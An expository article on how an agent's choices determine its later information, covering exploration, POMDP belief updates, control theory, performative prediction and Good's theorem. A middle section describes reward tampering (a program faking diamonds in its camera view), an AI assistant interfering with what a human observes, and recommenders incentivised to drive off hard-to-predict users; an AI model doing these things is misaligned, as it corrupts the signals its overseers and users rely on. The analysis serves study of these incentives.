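# How an Agent's Incentives Change When Its Earlier Choices Determine Its Later Information

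## What it means for choices to determine later information

In economics, control engineering and machine learning, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes, chooses and receives results, such as a person, a firm, a controller in a chemical plant or a computer program. In the simplest theory of decision, the agent's information is fixed, and the agent picks the best option given that information. When an agent acts more than once, however, its present choice often determines what it can observe before the next one. A doctor who prescribes one drug sees how the patient responds to it, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call this property interactivity and contrast it with classical statistical learning, where the learner receives a finished dataset and has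 no control over how it was collected.

An agent whose choices determine its later information has reasons to act that don't arise in a one-off decision. It may benefit from acquiring information, avoiding it, making its surroundings easier to predict, or even corrupting its own readings. It may also end up with false beliefs that it had no reason to want.

### A choice in two periods

Suppose an agent chooses twice between two options and wants the largest expected total reward. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The untried option is good with probability 0.4, in which case it gives 1 each time; otherwise it gives 0 each time.

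Suppose also that the agent will learn the untried option's quality before its second choice, whatever it does first, perhaps because a neighbour is about to try it and will report back. If the agent plays safe now, it earns 0.5. In the second period it takes the untried option if that turned out good and the safe one if not, which is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, for a total of 1.2. If it tries the untried option now, it expects 0.4 and then the same 0.7, or 1.1 in total, so it should play safe now.

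Without the neighbour, the agent learns the option's quality only by trying it. Trying first is still worth 1.1. Playing safe first teaches the agent nothing, so it plays safe again and ends with 1.0. The agent should therefore try the option first. Only the link between choice and information has changed, since the payoffs and probabilities are the same as before.

The information is worth 0.2 here, since the second period yields 0.7 with it and 0.5 without it. Trying the untried option lowers the expected first-period payoff by 0.1. If the untried option is good with probability p, an agent with a neighbour should try it first only when p exceeds 1/2, while an agent on its own should try it whenever p exceeds 1/3. Between those two values, the lone agent should try the option even though its expected first-period payoff is lower than that of the safe option. Choosing an action partly for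 what it will reveal is called exploration. A myopic agent, which picks whatever is best for the current step alone, plays safe in this range with or without a neighbour, and on its own it never learns whether the untried option is good.

Researchers study this difference in bandit problems, which are named after the slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls it full feedback when the agent sees the payoff every option would have given, and bandit feedback when it sees only the payoff of the option it took. Many situations fall between the two. For example, a seller whose price attracts no buyer learns that a higher price would also have failed, but not whether a lower one would have worked. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting (choosing the option that looks best so far) to the agent seeing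 only its own payoff.

### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model for longer problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, defines it with six parts. The first three are the set of states S the world can be in, the set of actions A the agent can take, and the set of observations Ω it can receive. Transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) give the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. Observation probabilities O(s′, a, o) give the chance that the agent then observes o. Rewards R specify what the agent receives at each step. The agent never sees the state directly. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations.

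Histories grow without limit, but an agent that knows the model need not store them. It can carry a belief state b, its probabilities over the possible states given everything it has done and seen. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that nothing further about the past would help it choose better. After the agent takes action a and sees o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

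b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each of those three and tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries it west. If a wall blocks its movement, it stays put. If it then doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief in the fourth cell rises to 0.74.

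An action enters the formula through T, which describes how it changes the state, and through O, which describes what the agent is likely to observe in the resulting state. The two-period choice uses only O, because the option is good or bad from the start and no action changes that. The safe action produces the same observation in both states, so it leaves the agent's belief unchanged. Spaan gives the similar example of a bridge inspector who can learn the bridge's condition only by inspecting it, and must close the bridge to do so.

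Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, because "every action has both types of effect". A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and one that crashes into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. The tiger problem, a standard exercise discussed in the next section, includes an action that incurs a penalty and provides only an observation. The split between T and O is also partly a modelling convention. As Spaan notes, a modeller can record the last action as part of the state and then drop the action from O without losing anything.

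Control engineers had reached the same idea by 1960, when Feldbaum described what he called the dual effect. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) explains it as the interplay between a control's effect on the state and its influence on the estimate of the hidden quantities, and treats it as a case of the modern trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The effect is absent in a linear system with additive control and Gaussian noise of fixed size, where the controller can move the state but cannot change how accurately it will know the state. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, shows that the effect returns when the sensor's noise varies with the state. Suppose the state is a single number x, and before the next reading the agent's uncertainty about it has variance 2 whatever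 the agent does. If the sensor's noise has variance 1 everywhere, a reading cuts the agent's variance to 2/3 wherever the agent goes. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², as for a sensor that works best close to a beacon, an agent that stays at 0 still gets down to 2/3, but one that moves to 2 faces a noise variance of 5 and gets down only to about 1.43. Corva's everyday examples are walking closer to read a sign and switching on a light before searching a room.

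Caution can also keep an agent from getting information. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) considers a controller that does not know how strongly its input affects the system. One common cautious design shrinks the input as that uncertainty rises. A small input yields little evidence about the strength of its effect, so this design can prevent learning entirely. A controller that plans ahead may do best with an input somewhat away from zero, because the system's response will give it information.

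### Three ways a choice affects later information

An agent's choices can determine which outcomes it sees. An employer learns how well the people it hired do the job and learns nothing about those it turned away. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe the same pattern in lenders, who see repayment only from people who got a loan, and in predictive policing programs, which register crime only where officers patrol. An agent's choices can also drive away people it would have learned from. If a speech recogniser serves non-native speakers badly, some of them stop using it, and its later training data come increasingly from native speakers.

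Other choices change the thing observed. For example, if a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers may switch to that road and fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this self-negating forecast along with a self-fulfilling one, in which people click on a video because a recommender predicted they would like it and displayed it prominently. Prediction is called performative when publishing or using the prediction changes what it predicts. Lending can involve this effect as well as selection. Pagan and colleagues note that a lender who expects a borrower to default may charge a higher rate, which makes default more likely.

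Finally, an agent can damage the channel through which it observes. A household that takes the battery out of a smoke alarm gets silence whether or not there is a fire. According to a US National Fire Protection Association fact sheet that draws on a 2015 report by Marty Ahrens, the battery was missing or disconnected in 46% of home fires in which an alarm was present but did not operate. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. These households presumably wanted quiet, but they also lost the information the alarm would have given them.

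*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models this kind of damage in the POMDP by making the observation depend on both the state and a sensor setting that the agent can alter. In its example, a program earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its view of a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to that view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding them would increase its reward, but the program also has a reason not to, since it may need the same camera to navigate.

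*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise test for "less informative". One signal is at most as informative as another if someone who had the second could produce the first without knowing the state, perhaps by using random noise. An action interferes with observation if some alternative has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gives a more informative signal. Emmons and colleagues apply the test to an AI assistant that affects what a human sees, but it also works for an agent that affects its own view. They also show that a person who knows how the assistant behaves can still hold well-calibrated beliefs under interference, though with more uncertainty. By the same reasoning, an agent that remembers taping over its lens and allows for it has lost information without being deceived.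 It would form false beliefs only if it forgot the tape or failed to allow for it.

Whether an action changes the world or damages the observation channel depends on what the observation is supposed to track. If a picture is placed in front of a camera meant to monitor diamonds, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, but its image no longer tracks the diamonds. Some cases fall in between. For example, a video recommender affects its own measurements of watch time by choosing which videos to show, even if the viewer's interests stay the same.

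### Incentives, and data that narrow without one

An agent has an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise its score, whatever the score measures. An agent can have an incentive without acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having an incentive from two further conditions. The incentive is learnable by a particular method (the paper's word is "revealed") if that method, with enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour.

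Krueger and colleagues' main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive away the difficult ones, because doing so would raise its score. This would be a self-induced distribution shift, a change in the data a system receives that its own behaviour causes. A myopic learning method, which ignores how today's recommendations affect who visits tomorrow, may never learn to do this. A method that compares results over whole periods of operation might, but even then the behaviour may not appear, because working out which recommendations repel which users could be too hard. Krueger and colleagues devised small tests to distinguish these cases, which are covered later with the experiments on learning algorithms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related distinction between learning,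 which means fitting the present population better, and steering, which means moving the population to where prediction is easier, and a score that counts only errors rewards both.

Data can also narrow when nothing rewards the narrowing. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a small lending example. Nine in ten applicants are type A, one in ten are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum. A higher θ raises the model's estimate for type B and lowers its estimate for type A by the same amount. With data on everybody, the best setting is θ = 0, which treats the types alike. But if the lender deploys any θ above 0, it accepts only type B. Because these applicants all repay, retraining on their records pushes θ to the maximum, even though the population hasn't changed.

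If the maximum is 3, the model's average error on the whole population (its log loss) rises from 0.69 to about 2.75. By that measure the lender had good reason to avoid narrowing the data, but the data narrowed anyway because each round of retraining took the available records as given. On the accepted applicants alone, the error falls to about 0.05. A lender who scored the model on those records would see an improvement and so would have an incentive to narrow the data, though that incentive still would not be why retraining narrowed them. Removing an incentive therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour stops, as Krueger and colleagues also point out.

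Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, inherently has the same double effect. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on tracing the influence of training data, notes that each sample changes the program's policy and that the changed policy then collects the next batch. In a simulated landing task, it identifies samples whose immediate update looks harmful but which help in the long run.

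### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show that an incentive is present in a stated model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams that show which quantities influence which others. It proves criteria for telling from such a diagram whether an agent could gain by observing a variable or by influencing its score through one. The conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate, and we need observations to tell whether the diagram fits a real lender or program and whether that lender or program would find and pursue the incentive.

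Experiments can address pursuit because the experimenter controls the feedback. In the two-period choice, the experimenter can show half the subjects the untried option's result whatever they choose first, and show the other half that result only if they try the option. A systematic difference in first choices must then come from the link between choice and information, though it is harder to say how far the finding extends beyond those subjects and that task. Simulations can follow a system through thousands of rounds and compare algorithms under identical conditions, but they work out the consequences of rules their designers wrote. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift in users in their simulated news service occurs "by construction", but they could test whether one training method made it faster or larger than another.

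Measurements of systems in use describe the real world, but the decisions made in using those systems limit what can be measured. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have appeared in court or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. Credit records similarly don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, and researchers have found that tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants misstate both accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

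## What a planning agent will pay to know more

In the two-period choice above, learning the untried option's quality was worth 0.2 to the agent, and trying the option meant giving up 0.1 in expected payoff. Longer problems need a general way to make this comparison, because an observation may become useful only many steps later, and sometimes only in combination with other observations. The standard method treats the agent's belief as if it were the state of the world.

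### Planning over beliefs

An agent in a POMDP cannot see the state, but it always knows its own belief state. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem with the belief in place of the state and the same actions. The reward for taking action a at belief b is the average of R(s, a) over the possible states, weighted by b. After each action, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from the observation it receives, and the next belief is random because the observation is. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that if the model used in the update is correct, the beliefs match the true probabilities of the states. The average is then the true expected reward, so the agent does not earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state.

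Let V(b) be the most the agent can expect to earn from belief b onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that follows from taking action a and observing o, and γ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that shrinks later rewards. The equation has no separate term for information. Information raises an action's value only through V(b′), by letting the agent make better choices afterwards.

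The size of that credit depends on the shape of V. A complete plan fixes an action for now and a further action for every observation that might follow. Its expected reward at belief b is the average of its rewards in the separate states, weighted by the probabilities in b. With two states, this reward plots as a straight line against the probability of one of them. The agent uses whichever plan is best at its current belief, so V follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines. That edge is convex, meaning that a line segment joining any two points on it never passes below it.

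Suppose now that an action leaves the state alone and only produces an observation. The observation will push the belief one way or the other, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one. Because V is convex, the average of its values at the new beliefs is at least its value at the present belief. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, apply it to actions that also change the state: an agent that will see the next observation does at least as well as one that must plan without it. (This is the core of the theorem that free information never hurts, which has exceptions of its own.)

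In the last period of the two-period choice, V is the larger of p and 0.5, where p is the probability that the untried option is good. V is flat up to p = 0.5 and rises after that. At p = 0.4, V is 0.5. Full information moves the belief to 1 or 0, and the weighted average of V at those two points is the 0.7 found earlier. The gain of 0.2 comes from the bend in V at p = 0.5. A weak clue that moved the belief only to 0.3 or 0.5 would be worth nothing, because V is flat over that range and the agent could do no better than choose the safe option whatever the clue was.

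### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger and treasure are again placed at random and the problem starts over.

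Bayes' rule gives the agent's confidence after it has heard the tiger on the same side several times running, and with it the expected reward for opening the other door:

| Agreeing sounds | Confidence in the tiger's side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

A sound from the opposite side cancels one of these. In the long run, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two, which takes 2.7 listens on average. If the problem ended with the first door, waiting for a lead of three would yield more, about 5.2 compared with 4.0 after subtracting the penalty for listening. But each opened door starts a new round, so extra listening also delays the next treasure, which makes a lead of two better over many rounds.

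What Kaelbling and colleagues' agent hears is useful only if it can improve a later choice. With one step left, the agent can't use what it hears, and it listens when unsure only because losing 1 is better than expecting to lose 45 by opening a door. With two steps left, it listens whatever it believes, because listening can improve its final choice, while opening a door would leave it ignorant again for the last step.

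In a variant of the problem, the agent may also walk away with nothing. With one step left, listening only lowers its reward. The same is true with two steps left, because after one sound even the better door has an expected reward of −6.5, so the agent would walk away whichever side the sound came from. With three steps left, the agent can listen twice and open a door only if the two sounds agree. Both are right with probability 0.7225 and both wrong with probability 0.0225, so the two sounds together are worth 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100, or almost 5, which exceeds the total penalty of 2 for listening. A planner that evaluated only the next observation would never start listening, because one sound alone is worth nothing.

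Less accurate hearing can make an agent listen more. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy to 65%, the agent needed a lead of five before opening a door, which takes about 15 listens on average. It listened more because each observation was less informative and it had no good alternative. An agent with the same hearing that was free to walk away would not listen at all, because no lead would be worth the listening needed to reach it.

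### Probing and caution

Control engineers face the same tradeoff when an input both steers a system and helps them learn about it, which is called the dual effect. Alexander Feldbaum, the Soviet engineer who described the effect, showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best controller by working backwards from the last step with an equation like Bellman's. The calculation is usually too large to do in practice.

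Much of the later work looks for approximations that keep the motive to test. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish feedback control from closed-loop control. A feedback controller uses every measurement it has received, but it chooses its input without considering what later measurements will tell it. A closed-loop controller also allows for the fact that it will measure again and can react. Bar-Shalom and Tse approximate the expected cost of an input, for a closed-loop controller, as a sum:

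expected cost ≈ deterministic part + caution part + probing part

The deterministic part is what the input would cost if the present estimates were exactly right and nothing disturbed the system. The caution part is the cost due to present uncertainty and future disturbances. The controller can't reduce these, but its input affects how much they add to the cost. For instance, a large input through an actuator of unknown strength could make the system's next state very hard to predict. The probing part is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which the input can reduce by producing more informative measurements. In Bar-Shalom and Tse's example, caution favours a small first input, while probing favours a large one.

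That example has two steps. The state starts at 0, and at each step it becomes 0.7 times its old value, plus 3.5, plus b times the input, plus noise. The controller is penalised for large states and large inputs, and it doesn't know b. In one case its estimate of b is −0.5 with variance 0.5. A controller that treats the estimate as exact begins with an input of 2.53, while one that minimises the three-part sum begins with 1.33. Bar-Shalom and Tse searched for the true optimum with 10,000 simulated runs for each candidate input and found it at 1.63, so caution matters more than probing in this case.

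Probing matters more when the estimate of b is 0, so that the input is as likely to push the state up as down. According to that estimate, the input has no effect, so four of the methods that Bar-Shalom and Tse compared chose an input of 0. That input gave no information about b, which left no reason to act at the second step either, and the expected cost was 24.10. The controller with the probing term started with an input of 2.40, which showed roughly how the system responded and reduced the expected cost to 18.70. The optimum was 17.60, with a first input of 1.67, so the approximation probed harder than it should have.

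In each of the other six cases, a simpler controller that allowed for its present uncertainty but ignored future measurements did slightly better than the probing one. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this to the short horizon, which left little time to use what the controller learned, and to accidental learning. An input large enough to steer the system also reveals b, even if it wasn't chosen for that purpose. Deliberate probing is worthwhile mainly when the controller would learn too little from ordinary steering.

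A common design since then starts with a cautious controller, which may otherwise stop learning, and adds a penalty for poor estimates to its loss function. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, notes that this produces probing only if the penalty depends on the input the controller is about to choose. A penalty that is the same for every input does not change the choice.

### An exact price for exploration

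In one family of problems, there is an exact and fairly simple way to decide how much immediate reward an agent should give up to learn more. The agent chooses one of several options each round and tries to maximize its total discounted reward over endless rounds. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins, at first with David Jones, showed that the agent can achieve this by calculating a number for each option from that option alone, then always choosing the option with the highest number.

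This number, the Gittins index, is the sure payment per round that would leave the agent indifferent between two arrangements. In one, it takes the payment for ever. In the other, it tries the option for as long as it likes and switches to the payment whenever it wants. For an option with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the index is the largest ratio that any rule for when to stop can achieve:

index = max over stopping rules of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ÷ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ]

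Both sums run over the rounds before stopping. The index is easy to calculate for the untried option from the two-period choice, because one trial shows whether the option is good. The best rule is to keep a good option forever and drop a bad one at once, which gives an index of p ÷ (1 − γ + γp). With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the index is about 0.87, so the agent should prefer the untried option to any guaranteed reward below 0.87 a round, although it expects only 0.4 from the first trial. It should therefore be willing to give up to 0.47 in expected reward in the first round to explore. The index falls to 0.57 with γ = 0.5, and to 0.4 with γ = 0, when the agent cares only about the present.

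Suppose the agent also has an untried option with only a 0.1 chance of being good, and a safe one that pays 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the long shot has an index of 0.53. The agent should try the more promising option first, then the long shot if that fails, and take the safe option only if both turn out bad. The index lets the agent work out this order without examining every possible sequence of trials.

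The conditions are strict. The options must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about another, and each must stay unchanged while the agent isn't using it. Switching between options must carry no penalty, and the agent must discount rewards by the same factor each round, over an endless series of rounds. The tiger problem fails the independence condition because each sound is evidence about both doors.

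The index rule can fail when the number of rounds is fixed. Suppose two rounds remain, with no discounting, and each success is worth 1. Option A is equally likely to succeed always or never. Option B has a 2/7 chance of always succeeding and a 5/7 chance of succeeding half the time. The two-round index is 0.667 for A and 0.674 for B, so an agent following the rule would start with B. But if the agent uses the first result to choose the better option for the second round, starting with A yields 1.32 successes on average, while starting with B yields 1.29.

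### When the agent cannot compute the answer

Outside such special cases, the agent must solve the Bellman equation over all beliefs, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and more than 14 million of four. Most are not the best at any belief (only five of the 27 are needed), but finding the useful ones is hard. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) reports that the exact methods he tried could not solve a maze problem with only 20 rooms, six actions and eight observations. For problems without a final step, no algorithm can find the optimal solution in every case.

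Planners therefore approximate, and the approximation may discard the value of information. A widely used shortcut called QMDP computes the reward an agent would get if it could see the state. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes QMDP as treating all partial observability as disappearing after a single step. Its formula leaves out the observation probabilities. Because QMDP assumes the agent will soon know the state anyway, it gives the agent no reason to give up reward to find it out.

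QMDP gathers information in some problems but not in others, as Hauskrecht notes in correcting earlier claims that it never does. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, an agent that always saw the tiger would earn 10 a step, for a discounted total of 200. QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189 and opening a door at random at −45 + 190 = 145. So the agent listens, and it opens a door at the right time, when its confidence passes 0.9. But it listens only because listening loses the least reward while a step passes. If it could also wait without listening for a reward of 0, QMDP would value waiting at 190, and the agent would wait forever.

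*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops et al., 2025) uses a small guessing game to show this fault. The agent earns 1 for guessing which of two equally likely states holds. It can also wait, which reveals nothing and sometimes flips the state. The game is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.95, QMDP values the game at 0.95 and recommends waiting. The fast informed bound, a refinement that assumes the agent will learn the state one step late, gives 0.76 and also recommends waiting.

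These overestimates are still useful because a planner can discard any plan whose overestimated value is below what another plan is sure to achieve. Tighter overestimates let it discard more plans. Krale and colleagues tighten them by assuming that the state becomes known two steps late, and then further by giving more weight to uncertain beliefs. For the tiger problem, whose true value is about 19.4, the fast informed bound is 87.2, the two-step bound is 49.6 and the further refined bound is 40.5. Even the last is about twice the true value, so it still leaves out much of the value the agent loses by not knowing the state. Starting from the two-step bound nevertheless cut the solving time of SARSOP, a leading solver, from 616 seconds to 106 on a maintenance problem in which the agent must pay for an inspection to learn the condition of the parts. On some of the largest problems, the tighter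 bound took so long to compute that the older one initially gave better results.

Other planners choose only the next action, by simulating possible futures from the current belief. A standard one, POMCP, spends more of its simulations on actions that have done well in earlier ones. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) shows how this can make the planner underestimate an observation's value. A robot is in one of two hallways that look identical, and it doesn't know which. The positions of the goal, worth 100 points, and a trap, worth −100, are swapped between the two. The robot could find out where it is by entering a short side passage, and each ordinary move loses 1 point. The best possible plan earns 88. Over 100 runs, POMCP never entered the side passage and averaged 4.85. When the robot started one move away from the observation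 that would identify its hallway, POMCP averaged −36.

POMCP has difficulty here because the agent uses the information long after seeing it. A simulation shows that the passage is worth entering only if it goes in, comes out, walks the rest of the hallway and turns the correct way at the end. Few simulations do all of this, and after some poor results POMCP tries the passage less often. It has no trouble with the tiger problem because the reward comes soon after the first sound. Pokharel added a bonus for actions that reduce the entropy of the belief, a measure of how widely it spreads over the states, and the average rose to 82.35. With longer hallways the bonus still helped, but the average was 52.66 out of a possible 86.

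A bonus for reducing uncertainty can also mislead, because an agent may be uncertain about many things that don't affect its choices. In the terms used earlier, V may be flat in the direction the belief would move. Laouar and colleagues tested a planner whose bonus depends on the entropy of observations. The formula differs from Pokharel's but has the same purpose. The planner came last on all three benchmarks, and on two of them it did worse even than a planner that ignored future observations. Pokharel's hallway was an unusually good case for such a bonus, because the robot needed to know the only thing it was uncertain about.

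Laouar and colleagues' own planner, VOIMCP, estimates the value of information directly. It considers two versions of every action, one where the plan branches on what the agent observes and one where the plan ignores the observation. It favors the second unless using the observation would raise the estimated value by more than a set fraction κ, which was between 1% and 3% in the main experiments. Ignoring an observation saves computation. One benchmark, where a robot chases a moving target, has about 1.5 million possible observations, and a planner that branches on each one uses up its simulations before it has searched far ahead. With 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, VOIMCP earned the highest average reward on all three benchmarks and searched deeper than the standard planner.

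Laouar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the planner can lose by skipping observations. If its value estimates are accurate, the loss is at most κ ÷ (1 − γ) times the largest total reward the problem could allow. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95 that is 20%, so small losses at each step can add up. The larger risk is that the estimates are wrong. They warn that when an observation is valuable but the search fails to find out why, the planner may keep choosing not to look, as in the hallway problem. Their method also addresses a narrower decision than the one in the tiger problem. In their benchmarks the observations arrive whatever the planner decides, and skipping them saves computing time, whereas the tiger agent must decide whether to give up reward to get the observation.

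Some systems are built to gain information. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) concerns an observer that must work out what another agent is trying to do and can choose actions that help it tell. The observer's objective includes this information, so an observation can have value even if no later choice depends on it. A reward for certainty suits such a task, but in the tiger problem it would reward the agent for listening long after it knew enough to open a door.

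## When a rational agent refuses free information

Information can be worth paying for, so it seems that an agent should never refuse it when it is free. In a 1967 note, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that a bettor who gathers free evidence before betting can expect to do at least as well as one who does not. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its evidence.

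The argument is older than Good's note. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a version about repeated bets in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved a similar result in two manuscript pages that he never published.

### The theorem and its premises

Suppose an agent must choose one of the acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and the utility U(Aⱼ, Sᵢ) of each act depends on which state Sᵢ holds. Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation with possible findings E₁, E₂ and so on. Define

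g(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ and Eₖ) U(Aⱼ, Sᵢ)

The term g(j, k) is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the finding is k. Summing g(j, k) over all findings gives the act's total expected utility. An agent that chooses without looking must pick one act for all findings, so it expects maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k). If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each finding, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k).

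Let A* be the best act to choose blind. After any finding, A* is still available, so the best act at that point does at least as well as A*. Adding over the findings gives Good's theorem:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if one act is best, or tied for best, after every possible finding. This restates the convexity result from the previous section.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, which wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If the agent bets without knowing which urn was selected, it expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it learns the urn first, it bets only when the urn is X, and so expects 1.5. If X held eight black marbles and two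 white ones, and Y the reverse, learning the urn would still raise the expectation, to 1.1. An agent that learns the urn is Y declines the bet and expects 0, but the theorem concerns its expectation before it looks.

The proof relies on four premises:

- Looking costs nothing, and it changes neither the state nor what each act is worth in that state.
- The agent ranks acts by expected utility, using exact probabilities for the states that do not depend on what it chooses.
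- The agent knows that after looking it will update by conditioning, as Bayes' rule requires, and then choose by the aims it has now.
- The possible findings form a partition, which means that exactly one of them will turn out to be true.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms illustrates a violation of the first premise with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. To illustrate a violation of the third, Skyrms imagines a prisoner who should not look because his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

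Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even if the agent does not become certain of any definite finding, so long as it now trusts the beliefs it will have later. For example, if it supposes that it will later give a proposition a probability of 0.7, it must now give the proposition 0.7 on that supposition. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) also extends the theorem to evidence that an agent can express only as likelihood ratios, the factors by which the evidence favours one hypothesis over another.

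### When knowing spoils the result

An agent prefers a crime novel to a biography because it enjoys suspense. Before choosing, it can read a plot summary that reveals the novel's villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to the agent if it doesn't know the villain and 4 if it does, while the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, the agent would choose the novel and get 10. After reading the summary, it would choose the biography and get 6, so it should not read the summary. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adapts this case from Bradley and Steele.

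Bradley and Steele do not accept the detective story case as a counterexample. They argue that reading a detective story when one knows the ending is a different act from reading it in ignorance, so a summary that reveals the ending changes the available outcomes and is not free in Good's sense. A reader of Schwarz's post made much the same suggestion.

Schwarz traces the problem to the fourth premise instead. The agent's enjoyment depends on whether it knows who the villain is, not on who the villain is. When the agent merely supposes that the butler did it, it still expects to enjoy the novel. Once it learns that the butler did it, it no longer expects to, because it has also learned that it knows. Modeling this by conditioning would require each finding to include the agent's knowledge of it ("the butler did it, and I know that he did"). Such findings do not form a partition, since none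 of them is true if the agent never looks. Schwarz adds that the same holds in all realistic cases of learning, but in most of them it makes no difference because no payoff depends on whether the agent knows.

The redescription protects the theorem by making "free" a demanding condition, which information can fail to meet even when getting it takes no money, time or effort. But the agent's reason for avoiding the summary is just as strong as before.

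### When the decision to look is itself evidence

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose she is right 90% of the time whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theory values an act by the results the agent should expect on learning that she will perform it. Taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more.

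Now suppose the agent is offered a look inside the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. Skyrms points out that an agent who follows evidential decision theory will presumably refuse. After looking, it would take both boxes, because doing so is then worth $1,000 more, and people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. With the figures above, looking is worth $101,000 and not looking is worth $900,000, so the agent would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. The second premise fails here because the probabilities of the states depend on what the agent chooses.

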